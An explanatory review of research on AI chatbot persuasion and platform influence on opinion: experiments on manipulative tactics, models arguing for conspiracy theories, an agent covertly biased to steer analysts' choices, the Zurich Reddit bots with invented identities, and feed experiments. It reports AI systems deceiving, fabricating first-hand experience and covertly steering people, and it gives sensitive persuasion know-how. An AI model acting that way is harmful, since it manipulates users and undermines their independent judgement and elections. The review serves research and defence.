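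This evidence is partly indirect, because the researchers never varied the number of claims alone. Slowing the AI down also made people enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, although their ratings of its arguments and how much they had learned fell most. The researchers do not know why more claims help. Each claim may add a little, or people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A long list may also be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. That would help explain why personalisation adds so little, because a model that makes 37 claims does not need to predict which one will work.

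Claims do not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to produce many claims runs out of accurate ones.

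In the 2026 experiments, people were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (correlation 0.05). An operator who wants to spread falsehoods therefore has little reason to fear that the audience will catch them, although lies may not persuade better than the truth.

### Do manipulative tactics work better?

If AI systems persuade mainly through information, an operator may gain little from appeals to guilt or fear. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Google DeepMind ran the study using Gemini 3 Pro and included earlier results from it in the model's safety report. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another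 third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. The rest read one-sided cards without talking to an AI, so the comparison shows what the AI added to ordinary slanted text.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when the model had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Another language model identified the tactics, after the researchers had checked its judgements against human ones.

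The version of the model that manipulated more often did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, both versions were better than the cards at changing opinions and getting people to agree to sign a petition, and they did about equally well. Neither version clearly increased donations to a campaign group. On investments, both versions made people more likely to switch funds and to stake their own bonus. The manipulative version had an advantage only in strengthening preferences among people who were neutral or already leaned that way. On supplements, it reversed more people's preferences than the other version or the cards did.

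Some tactics may backfire. People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so something other than the tactics could explain these differences. For example, the model might have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

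Given these results, manipulative language is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. A model could pass a safety test that only counts such language and still persuade people very effectively with selected facts. The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the findings of the large British experiments may not hold elsewhere.

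### Promoting false beliefs

Most political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, but the evidence is usually against conspiracy theories, so they are a harder test for a persuader. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, with permission to lie. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three of the four experiments as false.

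In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. Arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average, but it produced more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the model's side when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

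These are changes from before the conversation to after it, without a comparison group that had no such conversation. Costello and colleagues point out that earlier experiments found almost no change in people who discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues' own participants were undecided at the start, so the results are weak evidence about people who firmly reject a theory.

Newer models differed widely in their effect on belief when instructed to promote the theory. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

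People were more cautious about what they would say in public. The researchers asked them to write a social media post about the theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a supportive post fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a model argued for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points, an increase that could be due to chance. If people behave the same way online, a false belief that a chatbot persuades people of may spread less than the change in private opinion suggests. However, someone can still act on a belief without posting about it, for example by refusing a vaccine.

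### Professionals with a biased assistant

People ask AI assistants for help with their work, and a hidden bias in that help could influence them without any open argument. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied this in the autumn of 2026. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 61 analysts experienced in working out causes from data. Fifty of them used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. They had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advice programme for its members.

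Each analyst made four choices of method before making a recommendation, such as how to measure a farm's productivity. Each choice was between two reasonable options, and a secret coin toss determined which one the agent would favour. The agent could not misrepresent the data and had to give way if the evidence went against its option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Reversing the agent's leaning raised the share who picked a given option from roughly 14% to 86%, a treatment effect of about 72 percentage points. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that the rate for individual choices ranged from 81% to 92%. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, but in only 6% when it agreed.

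Mediafax reports that 77% of the analysts reused the agent's arguments to explain their choices, but only 15% credited the agent. About half considered the final recommendation more their own judgement than the agent's. Obozrevatel adds that the agent had influenced this half about as much as the other analysts.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this difference was not statistically significant in the study's main analysis. By then the analysts had numerical results and a target to compare them with, although the agent's earlier advice could have affected those results.

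The rate is probably lower than 86% in ordinary work. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes that the study covered only one task and that Anthropic had deliberately set up the agents to favour an option. Following good advice on which of two defensible methods to use is also not a failure of judgement. The danger comes from scale, because a company that gave every copy of its agent the same leaning could push thousands of analyses in one direction, and the analysts would appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

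### How long the effects last

Most of a chatbot's effect on opinion fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their later experiments. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

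The AI's effect seems to drop quickly and then more slowly. If it lost 60% every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. After about four and a half months, the researchers did not detect a lasting effect on how much people donated from a new bonus, either for those who had talked to the AI or for those who had talked to the canvassers, relative to the comparison group.

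A campaign trying to swing a vote would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before polling day. A chatbot that someone uses every week could also renew the effect before it faded. The experiments mostly measured one conversation per issue, so they do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or people would stop listening.

### Labels and warnings

Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure people know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this disclosure protects people from persuasion. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that had secret instructions to persuade them. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. Nearly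 everyone knew even without the label, as 98% to 99% of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. The notices also depend on the chatbot operator's honesty, and a covert operator would leave them out.

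Teachers, public bodies or browser makers could give people a general warning about AI persuasion without an operator's help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning on 3,208 Americans. It explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side. They based the idea partly on evidence, including from Lin and colleagues, that people who distrust AI are less easily persuaded by it.

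In a study by Orchinik and Rand that has not yet been peer reviewed, a warning given just before a conversation with an AI model reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%, or about 2 points on the scale. Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable further difference. The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI. A warning given months earlier, such as in a school lesson, might have much less effect.

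Warnings have worked less well in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards certain books. One group learned beforehand that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. The researchers concluded that such measures appear insufficient. Even after a full explanation of the manipulation at the end, the share of people who kept their chosen book fell by only about 5 percentage points. People may examine a political argument more closely once they know its purpose but see no reason to give up a book they expect to enjoy.

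### Truth constraints and corrections

Developers can also limit what a model will say. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. It remained about as good at arguing against the theories. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts.

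Some of the effect survived because a selection of true facts can still mislead. GPT-5.2's behaviour shows that a developer can build strong resistance into a commercial model. But a company that wanted to mislead people with its own model, or anyone running a downloaded model, could leave such a rule out.

Correction worked well even after a model had misled people. In the first experiment, an AI argued for a conspiracy theory. The researchers then told participants that the AI had deceived them, and gave them a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The correction came immediately, from researchers who had a full record of what the model had said. Outside an experiment, someone would have to find out who had talked to the misleading chatbot and get those people to listen to a rebuttal.

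## Do these effects hold up outside experiments?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the topic and pay people to finish the conversation. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot, and most open one because they want help with something else. But they may also use the same chatbot for years. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* quotes a researcher, Fisher, who found that a few minutes with a biased chatbot shifted political opinions and asked what years of use would do. The closest test of long-term use so far lasted eight weeks.

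### An eight-week field experiment

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The second and third groups had an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation. Kalla registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

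| Change in opinion | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a 0 to 100 scale, if the standard deviation is 25 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Percentage points on a two-option policy question | 1 | 21 |

The open conversation had about the same effect as the conversations in the large British survey experiments, which moved opinion by 9.4 points. This shows that Kalla's participants could be persuaded on this policy and that the questions could detect the change, so stubborn participants or poor measurement can't explain why eight weeks of covert argument had so little effect.

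The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were the same size, each had about 1,050 people, and chance would typically shift a simple comparison of two groups by about 0.04 standard deviations. On that rough calculation, the true effect could be anything up to about 0.12 standard deviations, only a third of the open conversation's effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the range.

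### Why the open conversation did more

The covert effect is about 9% of the open one, averaged over everyone in the group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. The covert argument may have worked as well as the open one, but only 9% of people gave the chatbot a chance to make it. Or everyone may have heard the argument and it barely worked. In the first case, an operator could increase the effect by having the chatbot raise the topic itself. In the second, the operator would need a better argument or a different method.

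A chatbot is probably less persuasive when it hides its purpose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, about 61% of shoppers chose a sponsored book when the chatbot could promote it freely, and 40.7% did when the chatbot had to conceal its intent. Every conversation was about choosing a book, so a lack of opportunity cannot explain the drop. But the drop is much smaller than the tenfold gap in Kalla's experiment, which suggests that his covert chatbot was less persuasive partly because it had few chances to argue. The comparison is loose because people may change their choice of book more easily than a political opinion.

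The open conversation also gave the model time to present evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested which parts of a conversation matter when an AI argues against conspiracy theories. The persuasive effect clearly weakened only when the model had to argue without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did cutting the conversation from about 1,226 words to 588. A chatbot that makes its case in passing while helping with something else may have room for very little evidence.

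Timing may also have mattered. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade than the effects of what the covert chatbot said in the early weeks.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for assistants whose users choose the topic. It applies less to a campaign that starts the conversation, although people can still ignore its messages.

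### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment covered one economic policy. People may ask a chatbot about their health or a war far more often than about economic policy, which would give a covert persuader more chances to influence them. They may also hold weaker opinions on subjects they have just heard of.

Kalla's experiment also tested only one covert method, in which the chatbot waited for the topic to come up and then argued its case. An operator could instead have the chatbot steer conversations towards the topic, leave inconvenient facts out of news summaries or recommend sources that favour the operator's side. We can learn little from Kalla's result about how well these methods would work.

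No state or large platform ran the chatbot. A platform could show people the same message in their feed, their search results and their assistant, and use the feedback loop to learn which approach works on millions of users. A state could add penalties for people who disagree. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant.

### What earlier campaign experiments found

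Real political campaigns usually have small effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, covering advertising and contact such as canvassing, phone calls and post. Their best estimate of the effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero.

Campaigns persuaded people in two rare cases. In the first, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters who might change their minds. In the second, the campaign contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded. Most chatbot experiments resemble the second case, since they measure opinions straight after the conversation.

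Long conversations can do better on some subjects. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla found that door-to-door conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Campaigns are now trying to automate this kind of canvassing. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, says his firm has trained an AI to do it by text message.

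Chatbots look stronger than conventional campaign material in survey experiments. David Rand, who helped run the experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the effects were perhaps three to four times those of a standard political advertisement. But if an advertisement changes almost no votes in a real election, a chatbot four times as effective may still change very few.

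AI's advantage over people is also inconsistent. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) compared chatbot and human persuasion on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Among 5,267 participants, it found no consistent evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive. The chatbot wrote a median of only 281 words per conversation, about as many as a single reply from the AI that outperformed expert debaters in 2026.

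### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that posed as human users.

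According to Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, language models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model compared them in a tournament, and the system posted the winner after a random delay. In one version, a model first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Another version used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

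The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported success rates three to six times those of human commenters. Jaidka and Ahmed cite public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account. If all 33 accounts in the released data fell within that range, the AI earned roughly one delta for every four to eight comments.

This is evidence of persuasion outside a survey, but the setting was unusually favourable. Users of the forum had asked for counterarguments, and giving a delta takes no effort. A delta also does not show whether the person still held the new opinion a week later. Some users pointed out that the researchers could not be sure their bots were arguing with people rather than other bots.

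The researchers had already finished the experiment, according to Jaidka and Ahmed's timeline, though Jaidka and Ahmed call it "halted". The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, who told users on 26 April. Users objected that they had not consented and that the AI had profiled them and invented identities. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed bots. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team did not publish the paper.

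The moderators released 1,532 of the comments. To study the AI's tactics, Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label each comment and checked samples of the labels themselves.

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user, corrected them or reframed their premise | 93.3% |
| Cited an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 72.6% |
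| Appealed to first-hand experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to a social identity of the user or others | 46.1% |
| Claimed an identity for the writer | 42.9% |

A language model has no first-hand experience, so these appeals to it were fabricated, with invented identities that included a trauma counsellor and a survivor of abuse. Earlier research on the forum found that most human counterarguments make no claim to authority, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI's comments with human comments in the same threads.

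The analysis does not show which tactics worked. The released data do not link comments to the version of the system that wrote them, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments using a given tactic earned more deltas. The many outside sources fit the laboratory finding that AI persuades through information, but the false personal stories may also have helped.

The results of the Reddit and eight-week experiments are compatible. The AI did well on Reddit, among people who wanted to hear the other side, and poorly in the eight-week experiment, where it had to wait for people to bring up the subject. It may therefore be harder to get people to discuss a subject than to persuade them once they do.

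### From a laboratory effect to an electorate

A simple formula shows how much this could matter in an election:

Votes changed = N × r × e × s × d − c

N is the number of voters, r is the share the campaign reaches, and e is the share of those who engage in a conversation. s is the laboratory effect, the share of people in a conversation who switch candidates, and d is the share of those switches that last until election day. c is the number of voters the other side wins back.

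The inputs below are illustrative. Some come from real data, but the data cover different places and groups of people, so the result is not a forecast.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Voters (N) | 1,000,000 | Invented |
| Reached (r) | 50% | Invented |
| Engage (e) | 1.2% | Vector Political's 3 million texts led to 35,000 conversations |
| Switch (s) | 4% | About 1 in 25 Americans in a survey experiment |
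| Last (d) | One-third | Share of the American effect left after a month |
| Won back (c) | 30 | Invented |

The figures for texts and conversations come from CBS News. They count messages rather than people, so the share of people who engage could be higher if each person received several texts. Rand gave the figures for switching and lasting effects in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). He cautioned that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

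The campaign reaches 500,000 people, and 6,000 of them have a conversation. Of these, 240 switch candidates, and 80 still support their new candidate on election day. The other side wins back 30, which leaves 50 changed votes in an electorate of a million. If all million voters had taken part in the conversation and every switch had lasted, the same laboratory effect would have changed 40,000 votes.

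Because the first five inputs multiply together, doubling any of them doubles the result before the other side responds. What matters most is how far each one could realistically rise:

| Change to one input | Lasting switches, before the other side responds |
|---|---|
| No change | 80 |
| Reach all voters | 160 |
| 10% switch, as in Canada and Poland | 200 |
| No switches fade | 240 |
| 30% of those reached engage | 2,000 |

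Engagement matters most because it starts so low. A better model could persuade a larger share of the people it talks to, but even one that persuaded all of them would produce only 2,000 lasting switches. An equally good rival campaign could cancel the gain, and a public warning as effective as the one Orchinik and Rand tested would roughly halve the number of switches.

The owner of a popular assistant does not need to start conversations, so the calculation is different. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 42% of American adults said they used chatbots to look for information. Suppose one company ran all of those chatbots and used Kalla's covert method, and that this moved votes by 1 percentage point, as it did answers to his policy question. His estimate already includes people who never raised the topic, so the calculation needs no separate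 figure for engagement. The company would change 4,200 votes in a million before any of the effect faded, compared with 240 for the texting campaign.

That figure is probably too high, because several companies share the market, votes seem harder to change than opinions about a policy, and Kalla's estimate may be due to chance. But even a tenth of that figure would exceed the texting campaign's 240.

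### The argument from missing evidence

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the test results have not carried over to the real world. Tadepalli reasons that if AI can out-persuade the best humans, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its influence should be visible by now, but he finds no evidence that it is. His explanation, given in the subtitle on his own blog, is that AIs can win a debate but "can't make you listen".

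Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. He thinks being persuasive is easy compared with getting someone's attention or changing an opinion they already hold. He expects these two obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad.

The cost of persuasion supports this view. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. The estimate includes the cost of reaching people. AI can write text for almost nothing, so if writing had been the main expense, the total would have fallen much further.

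Little evidence has appeared partly because campaigns have only recently begun to use conversational AI. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seem to be "still very much in the experimental stage". The UK AI Security Institute, which helped produce some of the strongest laboratory results, describes the real-world impact as uncertain.

People's attention may also become easier to get as more of them ask chatbots about politics. Estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question asked, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat describes a Yale study of about 2,500 regular chatbot users before the 2026 midterm elections, in which 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. When users shared their political views,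 ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude did so in 40%. These figures may be higher than in ordinary use because the participants were in a study about chatbots and elections.

Political campaigns have begun to pay attention to what chatbots tell voters. Marketplace describes CampSight, a system that tracks what chatbots say about a candidate. One candidate for a transport board near Denver found that chatbots did not recognise the election he was running in, so he arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site. His aim was harmless, but a manipulator could use the same method to reach voters who are already asking chatbots questions.

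### How much the missing evidence proves

Covert influence is hard to detect. The Zurich researchers ran their accounts for four months, and the public learned of them only after the researchers had contacted the moderators. Investigators have exposed state operations that used AI, but finding fake accounts does not reveal how many people they persuaded.

Even a careful observer could miss a biased assistant. CITP Blog reports a test in which 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. They detected it by comparing answers with and without memory. If an operator gave every user the same slant, there might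 be no neutral version for comparison.

The lack of evidence therefore counts more against large effects than against small ones. If chatbots had moved a national vote by 10 points, pollsters would probably have noticed something strange. They could not have picked out a half-point shift among the many other things that move votes, and even Kalla, who had a control group, could not easily have distinguished it from chance.

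A shift that small can still decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. A campaign that changed votes at the rate in the texting example, 50 per million, would change 300 votes in an electorate of that size. That would move the margin by 600, because each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes it by two. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots seldom changed how Americans planned to vote, but could tip elections in which people have not made up their minds.

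A campaign cannot count on this, though, because it would have to guess which contests will be that close, and its opponents would concentrate their own efforts there. A small effect could occasionally decide a contest, but that doesn't mean an operator could reliably choose the winner.

An operator might also try to influence a few powerful people rather than the public. A population average is weak evidence of how well this would work. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* points out that an AI could target a person's close allies, constituents and social media feed as well as the person. The essay is about AI systems pursuing their own goals, but a human operator could use the same approach.

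The experiment with professional analysts gives this idea some support. The AI agent already had their attention, and most of those who had stated a preference changed it when the agent disagreed. But they had little personal stake in the choice. A minister or a general deciding whether to obey an unlawful order would have stronger convictions, more to lose and other people to consult. No experiment has tested AI persuasion on decisions like that.

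## What do large companies already have?

The hardest part of influencing people with a chatbot may be getting them to discuss the subject at all. Large platforms have less of this problem, because billions of people already look at their feeds. The companies also hold detailed records of how each person has responded in the past, and they can test a change on millions of users without telling anyone. Several experiments on real platforms show how much these advantages let a company change what people think and do.

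### How a feed or advertising system works

A platform records what it showed each person and what the person did next, and these records grow quickly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a study of alternative feeds, used a browser extension to collect 196 million items that volunteers saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months, along with 84 million reactions. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but the platforms can also record phone use.

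As on X, a model uses these records to predict each person's responses, and the platform ranks items by an objective, such as a weighted total of likes and replies. In advertising, the advertiser chooses the response it wants, such as a purchase, and says how much it will pay for one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says its auction scores each advertisement roughly as follows:

score = bid × estimated chance of the response + a measure of the advertisement's quality

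Suppose a shop bids $20 for a purchase, and the platform's model predicts that a user has a 0.5% chance of buying. A campaign group bids $5 for a sign-up, and the same user has a predicted 3% chance of signing up. If the ads are of equal quality, the campaign group wins, because its bid is worth an expected 15 cents ($5 × 3%) and the shop's is worth 10 cents ($20 × 0.5%). The campaign group doesn't need to see the user's data or know why she is likely to respond, so anyone with an advertising budget can make some use of the platform's predictions.

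A user who signs up after seeing an advertisement might have done so anyway, so companies measure effects by randomly assigning users to different advertisements or feed settings. These tests can be very precise on a large platform. If 2% of users normally take some action and each group has a million people, chance will typically move the difference between groups by only about 0.02 percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 2.1% would be easy to detect. A program can also run many tests at once and send more users to whichever version is doing best, a method known as a multi-armed bandit.

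A company can use these tests to improve only what it measures. It can record a click within seconds, but people vote in secret and only every few years. A company trying to win votes would have to tune its system to something else, such as survey answers or the political accounts people follow, and improving that measure might not change how people vote.

Language models have made it easier to change a feed's objective, because they can score posts for almost any quality someone can describe. Stray and colleagues built one feed that favoured posts showing compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another that replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. A feed's owner could use the same method to favour posts that make a government look competent or its opponents look dangerous.

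### The case that companies can already steer people

In March 2018, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, warned on Twitter that Facebook could soon become a "totalitarian panopticon". VentureBeat's *Google's François Chollet* quotes him as saying that Facebook had psychological profiles of more than two billion people, ran large experiments in changing behaviour and was trying to develop the best AI in the world. He argued that together these would give Facebook a powerful feedback loop. A feed also determines much of what its users read.

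Chollet's reasoning about the danger from Facebook applies to any company with a large feed and the ability to test changes to it. Google's YouTube, for example, also uses an algorithm to choose what people watch. Chollet himself thought the danger was unique to Facebook. Nautilus' *Is Facebook Really Scarier Than Google?* quotes him as saying that no other company combined an opaque feed, large experiments on mood and opinion, and an election scandal.

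Since 2023, some writers on AI safety have argued that companies and governments can already steer people's thinking and have probably done so. They point out that a company's software can try many combinations of posts, keep whatever moves a measured outcome and so discover methods that no psychologist would have thought of, all without a theory of psychology. For example, it might discredit an idea by showing it mostly in posts by people the user looks down on. The user would then avoid the idea and believe this was her own judgement. The software could also learn which methods make users suspicious and avoid those methods. Since governments compete to influence opinion, these writers expect them to obtain such methods by hiring platform staff or pressing companies to cooperate.

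It is documented that platforms hold data on their users, test changes on millions of people and alter feeds without telling users. But the claim that anyone has secretly searched for ways to change political opinions, found powerful ones and used them is an inference from motive and opportunity. No leaked document or measured effect supports it. The lack of evidence could mean that this was kept secret or that it never happened.

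Automated testing can find only effects that exist. If no combination of posts changes a firm conviction much, more tests will mostly turn up flukes. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a feed can influence people.

### Facebook's experiments on its users

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook put a reminder to vote at the top of about 60 million people's feeds. It included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,044 people saw the reminder without the pictures, and 613,096 saw no reminder. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) matched 6.3 million users to public voting records to measure whether they had actually voted.

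Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' pictures than among those who saw nothing. The reminder without pictures made no measurable difference. For each close friend who had seen the version with pictures, a person was about 0.22 points more likely to vote, though chance could have produced an effect nearly that large. Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder added 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 through close friends, which together come to about 1,400 for every million adults of voting age. The invented texting campaign in the previous section changed 50 votes per million, but each counted twice towards the margin because the voter switched sides.

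Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found the effect again in the 2012 presidential election. A similar reminder raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated that it brought out about 270,000 more voters, two-thirds of them through friends.

Facebook did not choose its audience by party, but the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that a company could show such a reminder only to likely supporters of its preferred candidate. Suppose it went to the half of users who seemed most likely to support that candidate and brought out 135,000 extra voters. If 80% of them voted as the company hoped, the candidate's national margin would grow by 81,000 votes without anyone being persuaded to change sides. Florida has about 6% of the country's population, so its share would be nearly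 4,900 votes, about nine times the 537 that decided the state in 2000.

Facebook also tested whether a feed can affect people's emotions. For a week in January 2012, it hid some emotional posts from 689,003 users without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words. The largest differences were about 0.02 standard deviations, and the words people post may be a poor guide to how they feel. The public learned of the experiment only when the researchers published it, more than two years later.

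### Turning the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics on experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one of them, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the usual feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Stray and colleagues report similar results from related experiments that reduced reshared posts, showed users less content from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements.

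These results are the best evidence against the claim that feeds control what people think. But Bagchi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2024 that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to reduce unreliable news, so the comparison group may have seen less of it than usual.

The experiment on X's For You feed mentioned earlier also suggests that turning an algorithm off is a poor way to measure the effects it had while it was on. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching in each direction.

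| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the last column could be due to chance. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, more than three times the effect of eight weeks of covert chatbot persuasion in Kalla's experiment. Neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed.

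Gauthier and colleagues think the difference between the two columns comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to it began following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use may therefore keep seeing the accounts it introduced. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect.

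Separate evidence suggests that following new accounts can change opinions. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used quiz incentives to get young American adults to follow video creators during the 2024 elections. Following progressive-minded creators moved their policy views to the left. A feed may therefore have a more lasting influence through the accounts it introduces than through the order of its posts.

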